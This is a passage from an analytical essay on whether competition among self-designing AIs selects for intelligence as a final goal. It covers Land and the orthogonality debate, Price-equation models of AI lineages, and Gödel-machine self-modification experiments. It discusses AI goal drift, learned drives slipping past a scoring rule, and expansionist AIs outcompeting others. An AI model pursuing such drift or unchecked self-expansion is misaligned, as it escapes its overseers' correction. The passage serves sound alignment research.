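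The pill is much like a risky successor. It offers a large increase in capability and an unknown probability that the original goal will survive. Land in effect recommends taking it whatever that probability is. This is good advice for an agent that values advancement as an end, but the probability matters to an agent that values something else. By disregarding it, Land assumes what he is trying to prove.

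His advice looks better if the agent is unsure what it ought to want. Taylor is inclined to take the pill because she thinks examined values are better than unexamined ones. If Gandhi's deepest wish is to do what is right, he might accept a smarter Gandhi's conclusions as corrections, even if they would shock him today. A paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips, so it has no interest in what a wiser version of itself would want.

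A reader of Taylor's review objected that Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for the way of becoming smarter least likely to disturb his values, or first work out what it would mean to preserve them. The reply was that thinking hard about ethics also changes people's values, so this cautious Gandhi would still be taking the pill, only slowly. But the first reader pointed out that some people study the foundations of ethics, decide that there are no moral truths, and conclude that they should keep the values they have.

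Even if an agent can't predict how its goals might change, it can take precautions. For instance, it could keep an unmodified copy of itself to review each change, with the power to reverse it. Such precautions may fail for the same reasons that it's hard to pass a goal to a successor. But the agent would then have lost its goal against its will, and the failure wouldn't make intelligence the most likely new goal.

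Another participant compared a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and noted that curiosity and the desire for complexity seem to grow with intelligence. This is suggestive, but all the examples except the thermostat are animals that evolved on Earth, where curious animals often found more food. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether curiosity comes with intelligence as such, or whether an AI built in some other way would have it.

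### Room for other goals

At times Land seems to claim that a mind with a will to think can't also be devoted to anything else. In the discussion of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one participant read "Stupid Monsters" as saying that intelligence has to be a final goal and that other things therefore can't be, but thought the inference was false and asked for an argument. Many goals that aren't about growth still require a mind to keep growing. For example, two people who want to be friends forever will want to keep developing in ways that each finds interesting.

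A participant sympathetic to Land answered that the will to think has to be a drive, but in principle doesn't have to be a final goal. A system only has to keep other drives from defeating that drive if it is to remain intelligent. This makes the second premise much easier to accept, but it gives up most of the conclusion. A paperclip maximizer has such a drive for as long as thinking helps it make paperclips. The participant described one that spends most of the universe's history improving its intelligence and turns to paperclips only near the end, and called it an edge case for Land's theory, but it is also a very clear example of wanting intelligence only as a means.

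Taylor likewise sees no conflict between the will to think and other values, as long as those values give a person reasons to think. Someone who admits to wanting friends may even think better, because they no longer have to hide that motive. An AI could therefore value advancement as an end alongside other things, and give up some advancement when the others mattered more.

The same exchange produced a more concrete account of how an AI might lose a goal. Suppose one part of its mind is a simple rule that scores possible futures, while the other parts learn and improve. The improving parts might develop their own drives and find ways around the rule, which is too simple to stop them. People may be a bit like this. Evolution gave us a system that rewards us for things such as eating sugar, but we often make plans that ignore it.

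This could happen without the AI ever deciding to change its goal, so the objection that agents protect their goals would not apply. But the new drives could be for anything the other parts had learned to pursue. The participant suggests that a MIRI researcher could accept that early AIs would lose their original goals this way and still expect a later AI to settle on some final goal and keep it.

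### Whether the devoted intelligence wins

Land's third premise is supposed to determine which of the possible ends prevails. Some agents will follow the will to think and others won't, whatever anyone concludes about it, and he asks which of them will win. A reader of *Of Machines and Monkeys* summed up his answer as "intelligence survives", adding that people who don't value intelligence for its own sake would do well to favour it anyway. But if that is good advice, agents with other goals can follow it too, and it is unclear what advantage agents that value intelligence as an end would still have.

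One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* questioned whether the more intelligent side always wins, citing ants, which have flourished by being well suited to their surroundings. Small AIs could have further advantages over ants, because they could copy themselves very easily and adopt one another's useful mechanisms. A huge and varied population of them might beat a few very clever agents. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

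Another commenter argued that because all thinking uses energy, selection works against any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Greater intelligence has repeatedly given living things access to new sources of energy. But if no new sources are left to find, the most competitive design may be quite stupid. At the extreme, space might fill with "locusts", self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume whatever energy they reach.

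Land's defenders replied that intelligence also helps agents obtain energy, and that the most intelligent species on Earth has the greatest capacities. They added that a swarm of probes with a bad strategy could lose to a force that included some very intelligent members. These are good reasons to expect some intelligent agents to survive, but they don't show that further increases in intelligence will always be worth the resources they use, as the third premise requires if competition is to push every successful lineage towards advancement. The defenders themselves expected an ecosystem of agents with different levels of intelligence.

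### From possible minds to likely ones

Before writing *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace (a username) compiled Land's posts on the subject for the discussion site LessWrong. In "Stupid Monsters", Land ridicules the idea of a superintelligence that serves an imposed goal. lumpenspace concedes that such a mind could exist but denies that training and competition would be likely to produce it.

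Some critics thought that nobody disagreed with this. One called it trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. He pointed to Yudkowsky's strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with a strange goal needn't be twisted or inefficient. He read the thesis as being about what somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and not about minds that come out of training or a competitive search. lumpenspace replied that people often draw the larger conclusion, and cited a poll from another online forum in which 14 of the 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some people do make this mistake.

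Lumpenspace's main addition to Land's argument is the "compute penalty", an account of why a simple goal would be a burden. An AI has to represent its goal in terms of some picture of the world. If it learns that the picture was wrong or too crude, it has to work out what the goal means in the new picture.

Suppose an AI starts with the everyday idea of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds paper. It later describes the world in terms of fundamental physics, which does not distinguish wire from other matter. It must then decide which arrangements of particles count as paperclips, including whether a clip still counts if it is too small to hold paper or if paper no longer exists. A further advance in physics might raise these questions again. lumpenspace argues that in a ruthless competition, an AI that has to keep translating its goal in this way may lose to rivals that pursue power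 more directly.

The difficulty is real, and several critics pointed out that people who worry about AI have discussed it for years as "ontological crises." But a goal of greater intelligence also needs translating, and intelligence may well be harder to define than paperclips. Legg and Hutter had to choose how much weight to give each environment before they could say which of two agents was more intelligent, and others define intelligence without mentioning goals. One commenter observed that a mind could become more intelligent in endlessly many directions, just as there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to learn. An AI that wanted advancement would have to decide which of these directions counted, and might have to decide again whenever its understanding of minds improved.

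A paperclip maximizer could also put off most of the translation by doing science and collecting resources first, then deciding exactly what a paperclip is when it came to make them. lumpenspace anticipates this reply and accepts that an AI needn't value intelligence as an end in order to pursue it. But lumpenspace thinks that in the long run, selection also depends on whether an AI's motives hold up when it reflects on them and meets things it never expected. The essay gives no numbers to show whether the remaining disadvantage is large enough to affect selection.

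### People as evidence

Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent beings whose goals began as products of selection. lumpenspace takes them as weak evidence that such goals broaden as intelligence grows. People use contraception, build monasteries, study abstract mathematics and care about fictional characters. Someone who knew nothing about humans would be unlikely to guess from a rocket launch or a particle accelerator that human goals began with storing calories and attracting mates.

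The usual reply is that we build rockets out of an ancient drive for status or exploration. lumpenspace thinks this supports the argument, because an urge to see the next valley has turned into a wish to map the oldest light in the universe. If intelligence changed our goals in this way, lumpenspace asks, why would a far greater intelligence keep a goal as narrow as making paperclips?

This is a fair argument against expecting goals to stay exactly as they were. It gives less support to the idea that they all lead to intelligence, because human goals have broadened in many directions. lumpenspace mentions Las Vegas and people who ruin their lives over chess. Taylor recalls a game at Stanford in which friends tried to guess one another's highest value. The group settled on answers such as "my family" for most players, but somebody guessed computer science for Taylor, and she didn't object.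 She considers herself unusual in this. One group of friends proves little, but they were presumably quite intelligent, and most did not put thinking first.

Contraception is an awkward example for this argument because it shows that intelligent beings can come to act against what selection favoured in their ancestors. If AIs are like us in this, a lineage that selection had shaped to pursue greater intelligence might one day lose interest in it.

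lumpenspace also supposes that an AI would have to be strangely oblivious to take over the world without noticing that its goal was a leftover from training. A commenter replied that the AI would notice and not care. The commenter knew that evolution had produced his own values by accident, and he still held them. He added that lumpenspace gives reasons why selection might remove a goal that was costly to pursue, but no reason why an AI would reject a goal merely because of its origin.

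To its credit, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* ends with a list of findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
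- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs.
- A single dominant AI fixes a simple goal in place before selection has had time to act.

lumpenspace expects none of these. The essay instead predicts that capable systems will develop more abstract motives that depend more on context, and that the winners will devote more and more of their behaviour to improving their intelligence. One reader agreed with the general view but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

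Testing the prediction about the winners wouldn't show whether lumpenspace or Bostrom is right, because Bostrom would expect the same behaviour from a paperclip maximizer. The prediction about motives is more useful, because if an AI's goals became more abstract, that would be evidence against a fixed goal. But those goals could become more abstract without being about intelligence.

### Neither independent nor locked together

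Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, while Land describes a diagonal, along which greater intelligence brings an agent closer to one particular end. Taylor, who proposes the obliqueness thesis, thinks both pictures are wrong and suggests that if we keep the metaphor at all, the angle is somewhere in between.

Part of her case against Bostrom is about consistency. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. A trader can charge it a penny to swap its apple for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. The agent is then three pence poorer with nothing gained, and the trader can start again. Economists call this a money pump. An agent with many complicated preferences would need a lot of computation to make sure none of them formed such a loop.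 More intelligent agents should therefore tend to have more consistent preferences, so preferences are not independent of intelligence.

An agent also can't have preferences about things it is unable to think about. Taylor asks how a rabbit would like us to arrange the stars. The rabbit has no view, and making it intelligent enough to have one would add to what it wants, not just help it get what it already wanted. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the general point that an agent's values can't be neatly separated from its beliefs as those beliefs improve, because some values depend on the language, concepts and self-image that the agent thinks with.

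Against Land, Taylor points out that perfectly consistent agents can have very different goals. One could want paperclips and another stamps, and no trader could exploit either. She knows of no good reason to think a very intelligent agent with a fixed goal is impossible in theory, though she is much less sure that anybody could build one or that one is likely to arise.

A participant in the discussion of her review made a related point about ontological crises, in which an agent's old concept breaks down. The agent may have several reasonable ways to extend the concept, and must to some degree choose what to be. If it only looks for the nearest equivalent of its old goal, it treats this choice as translation. If it gives up on the old goal and adopts whatever works, it doesn't really choose either. The participant complained that debates about orthogonality keep drifting toward these two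 extremes.

In the comments on his essay, lumpenspace goes further than Taylor and argues that the distinction between instrumental and final goals no longer holds at the limit. Taylor's account of the near future shows why someone might think so. She expects an AI friendly to humans and a paperclip maximizer to start the same way, by turning much of the Earth into computers, collecting the Sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy. Their purposes would differ, but the difference might not matter for millions of years.

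For that long, a lineage could keep advancing while its final goal made little difference to what it did, but it would still have that goal. When it came time to use the resources, one AI would make paperclips and the other would build something that people might like.

If Taylor is right, each AI in a chain has to extend the goal it inherited to things its builder could not conceive of, and there may be more than one consistent way to do that. Two lineages that began with the same goal could end up wanting different things, and one might come to want advancement for its own sake. But becoming more intelligent would not by itself make both want it. Land's conclusion would follow only if competition removed the lineages that wanted anything else.

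## Which lineages multiply

Competition removes a lineage when others outgrow it, so the first question is which lineages grow, regardless of what they want. If a lineage of paperclip maximizers and a lineage that values advancement for its own sake multiply equally fast, competition favors neither. Which values a growing lineage would tend to hold is a separate question.

An AI's fitness is the rate at which its successors multiply, or the share of computing resources they receive. For software these are nearly the same, because a successor that nobody runs can't build anything.

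### Selection and redesign

In the earlier example of selection, 99 AIs each left two successors, one left three, and every successor was of the same kind as its builder. If AIs redesign their successors, a population can change both because some AIs leave more successors than others and because successors differ from their builders. In 1972 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects.

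Suppose each type of AI has a share *x* of the population, a fitness *f*, and a value *z* of some trait, such as a test score. Let *m* be the mean fitness.

1. Successors of a given type will make up a share *x* × *f*/*m* of the next generation.
2. If those successors have an average trait value of *z′*, the new population mean is the sum of *x* × (*f*/*m*) × *z′* over all types.
3. The old mean was the sum of *x* × *z*. Subtracting it from the new one gives the Price equation:

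change in mean *z* = Cov(*f*/*m*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*)

The first term, the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is positive if AIs with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The second term measures how the trait changes during inheritance. It is the average difference in the trait between successors and their builders, counting each builder once per successor.

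The trait can be fitness itself, meaning the number of successors an AI leaves. Suppose half the AIs leave one successor and half leave three, so the mean fitness is 2. If successors are exact copies, a quarter of the next generation will have a fitness of 1 and three quarters a fitness of 3, so selection raises the mean by 0.5, to 2.5. But if redesign makes every successor 0.6 less fit than its builder, the mean falls to 1.9, even though selection still adds 0.5.

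Without any redesign or mutation the second term is zero. The covariance of *f*/*m* with *f* is the variance of *f* divided by *m*, so the equation becomes:

change in mean fitness = Var(*f*)/*m*

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising when every AI is as fit as the fittest in the original population, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement beyond that level. A lineage that advances has to exceed it, and then the second term has to be included again.

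The neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses this equation to explain why results from biology don't carry over to AIs. Even in biology, the fittest type doesn't always win. If a slight mutation removes a very fit type's advantage, most of its offspring will be unfit, and a less fit type that tolerates mutation can outgrow it. In Harris's formula, fitness falls away from a peak in all directions. With two traits, a population on a narrow peak of fitness 3, about as wide as a typical mutation, grows in the long run by a factor of 1.15 per generation, while one on a peak of fitness 2 that is about three times as wide grows by 1.46. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

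DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population with a finite number of types usually settles into a stable mixture. But an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The second term of the Price equation could then be much larger than the first and could have either sign. The equation only breaks down changes that have already happened, so predicting what will happen requires some assumption about what AIs design.

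### A tree of possible programs

Harris pictures the possible programs as a tree that branches forever from one original program, with each branch leading from a program to another that it could design. The tree is a reasonable picture because there are so many possible programs that a lineage would almost never return to an earlier one, even though nearly all programs would crash or do nothing useful. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

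Two quantities determine how the population grows:

- *Q* gives the design probabilities. For each program, it is the chance that its successor, if it produces one, will be this program or that one.
- *f* is fitness, the computing resources that people allocate to a program's successors.

People control *f* but not *Q*, since they can choose whether to run an AI but not what it will propose. They might set *f* by how well each AI does some other job or by their own judgement of it. Harris draws separate conclusions about human utility and deception from that choice. He treats *Q* as a mechanical fact about what each program does when it runs, with no intentions involved.

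In each generation, the amount of each program is multiplied by its fitness, then divided among its possible successors in the proportions given by *Q*. This multiplies the total by the mean fitness. Over ten generations, the total grows by the product of ten mean fitnesses, and the tenth root of that product is the average growth factor per generation. Harris calls the long-run limit of this average the lineage exponent. It is a geometric mean over generations of the ordinary mean fitness within each generation.

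For a given average fitness, variation among successors in the same generation doesn't affect a lineage's growth, but variation between generations slows it. If half of an AI's successors have a fitness of 4 and half have 0, the lineage grows as much in the next round as if all of them had 2. But if one lineage's mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1 while another's is always 2.2, the first grows only fourfold every two generations and the second grows by a factor of 4.84, even though the first has the higher ordinary average, 2.5. A lineage can survive many failures in one generation if other successors do well, but it dies out if they all fail, because its total growth is the product of the mean fitness in each generation.

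### Which exponent wins

Harris first shows that fitness doesn't have to rise. In a tree with no branches, each program can design only one successor. If each successor is half as fit as its builder, fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one type to select from. Harris finds this counterintuitive, since it is hard to see why a self-designing AI would keep building worse ones. He adds that a temporary drop in fitness might be a necessary step towards a much better successor.

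His second result is that a descendant's lineage exponent is never higher than its ancestor's. This is because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's, so any growth in the descendant's line also counts towards the ancestor's. The result doesn't mean that AIs get worse. It holds even if the descendant started as only a thousandth of the ancestor's lineage, because the starting share makes no difference in the long run. Over 1,000 generations, a factor of a thousand changes the average growth per generation by less than 1 per cent, and over more generations by even less.

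If one part of the population has a larger exponent than the rest, its share of the population approaches 100 per cent. This follows from comparing two exponentials. If one group grows by a factor of 2.1 per generation and the other by 2.0, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation and eventually passes any number. But if the faster group starts out a thousand times smaller, it needs 142 generations to draw level at these rates, which is nearly 12 years at one generation a month.

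Equal exponents don't guarantee that both groups survive. In Harris's example, one line has a constant fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second line's size falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, and its share goes to zero.

### Three generations of a binary tree

Harris also works through a tree in which every program is equally likely to design either of two successors, one fitter than itself and the other less fit by the same amount. The first program has a fitness of 1, and fitness rises or falls by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. A program's name records its ancestry, with a 1 for each step up and a 0 for each step down.

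| Program | Fitness | Share of its generation | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 11 | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2 |

Program 1 is three times as fit as program 0, so it produces three quarters of the second generation. By the third generation its descendants make up 90 per cent of the population, and those of program 11 alone make up 52.5 per cent. Mean fitness starts at 1, stays at 1 in the next generation, then rises to 1.25 and then 1.45.

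Mean fitness rises even though half of the new designs in each generation are worse than their builders. Each pair of designs averages the builder's fitness, so the second term of the Price equation is zero and the whole gain comes from selection. In the first generation, the variance is 0.25 and the mean is 1, so mean fitness rises by 0.25.

Each exponent in the table is the fitness that the program's line would approach if every later step were a step up. Program 0's line can never get past 1, however well its descendants do, because the remaining steps are too small to make up for the first step down. Only programs that have never taken a step down keep an exponent of 2, though none ever reaches that fitness. In a process Harris calls winnowing, every other line eventually shrinks to a negligible share, so any AI in the distant future will almost certainly have ancestors that took only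 upward steps for a very long time.

### The copies that take over

The binary tree has upward steps built into it, and Harris wanted a condition that would make fitness rise on other trees as well. One candidate is that every AI has at least a fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees that the population's average growth factor will in the long run be at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, this minimum is only 0.2, and mean fitness can keep rising and falling forever. An equally fit successor may itself produce mostly bad designs, so each generation can lose most of what the last one preserved.

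He therefore strengthens the condition. Every AI must have a chance of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

As a numerical example of the proof, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the locked copies with fitness above 1.9.

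1. Some AI in the tree has a fitness above 1.9. Its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation forever.
2. Every AI with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiplies by at most 1.9.
3. Unlocked AIs with a higher fitness multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies. This leaves a factor of at most 1.8 for the rest.
4. So the locked copies above 1.9 outgrow everything else and take over.

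The same argument works for 1.99, 1.999 and any other threshold below 2, so mean fitness gets as close to 2 as one likes.

Harris proves as a corollary of this theorem that the share of locked copies, which build nothing new, approaches 100 per cent. This happens even if the AIs that are still designing are just as fit, because some of their successors are locked copies and no locked copy's successors return to designing. Suppose every AI has a fitness of 2, and a tenth of the designing AIs' successors are locked copies while the rest are new designs. The designers' share then shrinks by a tenth in every generation, to 35 per cent after ten generations and half a per cent after 50.

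In this model, selection raises fitness to its maximum, and almost the whole population then consists of AIs that have stopped designing. This counts against the idea that competition must produce a population that keeps advancing.

The outcome is less static if lineages can always get closer to the fitness limit without reaching it. In another of Harris's examples, fitness along the main line is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each program also produces locked copies. The copies still take over, but newer ones keep displacing older ones. If η is a tenth, the most common AIs in the thousandth generation are copies of a program from around the 90th. The population keeps improving, but it stays far behind a tiny number of designers. If fitness has no upper limit, the convergence theorem fails. Mean fitness then at some point reaches any given level, but programs with zero fitness can still repeatedly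 make up a large part of the population.

The theorem also assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever. That would be realistic if people allocated computers according to how well an AI did a fixed task with a maximum score. It would be much less realistic if they compared each AI with its current rivals, as AI companies and their customers tend to do. A copy of a 2024 model is as capable as it ever was, but few people would now give it as many computers as they did then. With that kind of selection, nothing could stay locked in Harris's sense, and an AI that stopped advancing would lose computers to its rivals.

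Harris calls the model extremely simplified. His AIs don't communicate, form alliances, or change what they design in response to other AIs or people. They can't merge their code with another lineage's either, because the branches of a tree never rejoin.

### Months instead of generations

The model counts generations, and every AI in it takes the same time to produce a successor. Real generations would differ in length, which can reverse the result.

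Suppose one lineage doubles every month and another quadruples every three months. In three months the first goes through three generations and grows eightfold, while the second goes through one and grows fourfold. If they start out equal, the monthly lineage is 16 times as large after a year and makes up 94 per cent of the population. Yet by Harris's theorem the second lineage should take over, because its exponent per generation is larger, 4 against 2.

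A lineage's monthly growth factor is its growth factor per generation raised to the power of one divided by the generation time in months. This is 2 for the monthly lineage and about 1.59 for the quarterly one. The quarterly lineage would have to grow more than eightfold per generation to outgrow the monthly one.

In the example, the monthly lineage could multiply faster even if its successors were plain copies of their builders and the quarterly lineage spent its three months designing something much better. The better design helps its lineage only if it brings in enough extra computing power to make up for the wait, or shortens the next generation.

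Harris's proof leaves out an advantage of locked copies, which is that copying an AI onto another machine takes far less time than designing and training a new one. But copying requires available computers. Once they are all in use, somebody has to switch off another program to make room for a new copy, and the speed of copying then matters less than who makes that decision.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

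Two small experiments let us watch lineages of programs grow. Both are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with testing.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with a program around it that gives it tools and instructions. The language model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, uses a record of that agent's test results to identify an improvement, and has the agent make the change to its own code. The new agent then takes a test of ten programming tasks, and a longer test if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

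The rule for picking a builder serves as *f*. It gives more weight to agents with higher scores and less to agents that already have many successors. If neither of two agents has any successors, one that solves half its tasks gets about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine successors and the other still has none, their weights are about the same. The rule is designed to keep any one lineage from taking over, and the agents can't change it.

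The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better file-editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. These changes also helped other language models. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks in the original program and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one.

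They also ran a version without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent. This is close to Harris's tree without branches. It made almost no progress, and its highest score was about 23 per cent. In the full version, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than the agents that built them. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

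### Whether a good program has good descendants

If the best lineage includes mediocre agents, an agent's own score may be a poor guide to which lineage to develop. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They took the finished trees from several such systems and found the best score among each agent's descendants. They then calculated how well the number each system uses to choose its builders had predicted that score.

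An agent's own score predicts how good its descendants become, but only weakly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects agents by their own scores, the correlation between the two was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. In a similar system called SICA, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27. Even the highest of these accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how good descendants become.

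Wang and colleagues' own system pools the results of an agent and all its descendants so far, a group biologists call a clade. This pooled figure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 and 0.63. They left the best descendant's branch out of the prediction so that the same result wouldn't count in both the prediction and the score being predicted.

Wang and colleagues' measure comes close to a lineage exponent, since it judges a program by its descendants. But Harris's exponent describes how fast a lineage multiplies, while their measure concerns how good its best member will be, so a lineage could do very well on one and badly on the other.

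Choosing builders by clade also led to slightly better agents. With the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine went from 40 to 56.7 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. SICA reached 50 per cent, but it kept running into errors after 360 tests. There were only 60 tasks, so these scores mean 34, 32 and 30 solved, and the differences are weak evidence. The saving in computing time was much larger, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though part of it came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

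### How much of the work selection did

A rising score could mean that the agents are good at designing successors, or that they make changes more or less at random and the system keeps the ones that happen to help. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines the published records of the Darwin Gödel Machine to determine which explanation is right.

In most rounds the system picked one of the builder's failed tasks at random and proposed an improvement based on it. If the changes were well aimed, the new agent should have solved that task more often than the builder's other failed tasks. In 145 cases it solved the chosen task 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 11.6 per cent of the time, so He found no sign that the changes were well aimed. On average, the changes also did little to improve general performance. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical change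 fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. The mean gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

Selection could act on these agents because they varied, successors resembled their builders, and higher-scoring agents were more likely to be builders again. A ten-point gap between two builders meant a gap of about 6.5 points between their successors on average. In a simulation of the run where the true average effect of changes was zero, the best agent typically reached 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the real run. Without the archive, the simulation gave 24 per cent, compared with a real figure of 23 per cent.

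Selection, the first term in the Price equation, could account for nearly all of the change. Harris assumes that self-design, unlike mutation, will be strongly directed, but in this experiment it seems to have been quite like mutation. The simulation used numbers from the same runs, so the match shows that selection would have been enough, but not that it was the only cause.

He also found no evidence that better agents made better changes, though Chalmers's proportionality thesis suggests they would. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because the language model stayed the same throughout and only the program around it improved. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024. In separate experiments with small language models, He found that showing a model its own failure can help it repair that failure but didn't reliably improve its performance on new tasks.

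Later systems try to improve the designs themselves. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a model that predicts the effect of a change before the agent makes it, and measures every descendant instead of only the best. Its median run had an average success rate of 29.5 per cent over 40 generations, compared with 17 per cent for Hyperagents. The share of generations that qualified for the full test was 45 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. A higher average among new designs is a gain in the second term, which selection can't produce.

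The headline scores of these systems don't measure progress from one to the next, because the systems used different language models and not always the same tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 for the newer Mendel Gödel Machine, which was already at 68.3 per cent before it had modified anything.

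Harris's tree rules out borrowing between lineages, but *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows it. An agent studies how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, then works what it learns into its own code. With an equal number of tests and modifications, this system went from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on a set of Polyglot tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9. Without borrowing, the new system reached only 74.6. The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't borrow either and still scored higher than that, so single runs may differ by several points through luck, and Liu and colleagues' budget allowed few repeats.

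If borrowing does help this much, a lineage's growth is a less complete measure of its influence. An agent's line could die out after a rival copied its best idea, and every later agent might then depend on an idea that did not originate with any of its ancestors.

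## Whether selection can tell an end from a means

An AI's values affect how fast its lineage multiplies only through what the AI does. So competition will favor AIs that value advancement as an end over AIs that value it as a means only if the two kinds behave differently and the difference helps the first kind multiply.

### What competition might favour

Land expects competition to favour intelligence, whereas Hutter expects it to favour a desire for computing resources. He argues that in a society of competing AIs, those whose goal is to acquire resources will get more of them and spread while the others perish, until nearly every AI has that goal. He expects the AIs to use up whatever computers there are, so adding more would not end the contest. They would be peaceful only where they had nothing to gain by fighting. He compares this to the way economic competition has largely replaced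 war, since modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

A third candidate is replication, whatever the replicators are like. Robert Bradbury had proposed on the Extropians' mailing list that advanced life would naturally come to want to stay invisible and not spread. Hanson (2003) replied that unless somebody controls the whole universe, the only natural preferences are those that lead to the most progeny, regardless of their other consequences.

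Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that every agent has a single "super goal", to exist. An apple tree makes apples because people then look after it, and a paperclip AI makes paperclips because people would otherwise switch it off. But Berglas applies the same reasoning to toasters, which are thrown away if they don't make toast, and a toaster doesn't want to exist. He has described which things last, which answers the population reading of the question but tells us little about what any of those things want.

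The three candidates can conflict. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into test tubes with everything it needed for copying. Shorter strands copied faster, and the strands soon lost most of their original length. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) uses the result, known as Spiegelman's monster, as a warning about what people might discard once technology makes it unnecessary. The experiment is also a clear case of competition favouring replication at the expense of complexity. Among people, Hutter reports, intelligence now goes with more power and wealth but fewer children, so it could be an advantage by one measure and a disadvantage by another.

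Hutter also expects competing AIs to become more intelligent, until their society consists of agents as close to AIXI as their computers allow. AIXI is the theoretical agent that scores highest on his measure of intelligence, but its goal is reward. Hutter thinks imperfect versions of it would probably improve themselves because that would bring more reward, and that AIXI would copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. So even the most intelligent population in his article would value intelligence only as a means to reward.

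### The patient paperclip maximizer

Hutter's argument has a gap at the first step. AIs that want resources as an end will get more of them than AIs that don't want them at all, but almost any AI wants resources as a means. Carl Shulman worked out how this affects competition between values, using the example of two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives.

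Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can compete with the Locusts, even though the Locusts have nothing but expansion to spend their resources on. The Eudaimonians can expand just as the Locusts do until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives.

The Eudaimonians would still need to send instructions for the later stage with their self-copying probes. But each probe already needs an AI, star maps and an enormous technical library, so Shulman guesses that the instructions might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

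The figures are guesses, but the argument holds even with much less favorable ones, and it applies equally to a paperclip maximizer. If it can plan ahead, such an AI will grow as fast as it can for as long as growth leads to more paperclips in the end. During that time it behaves like an AI that values growth and, if intelligence helps it grow, like a sensible AI that values advancement, so competition can't favor one over another.

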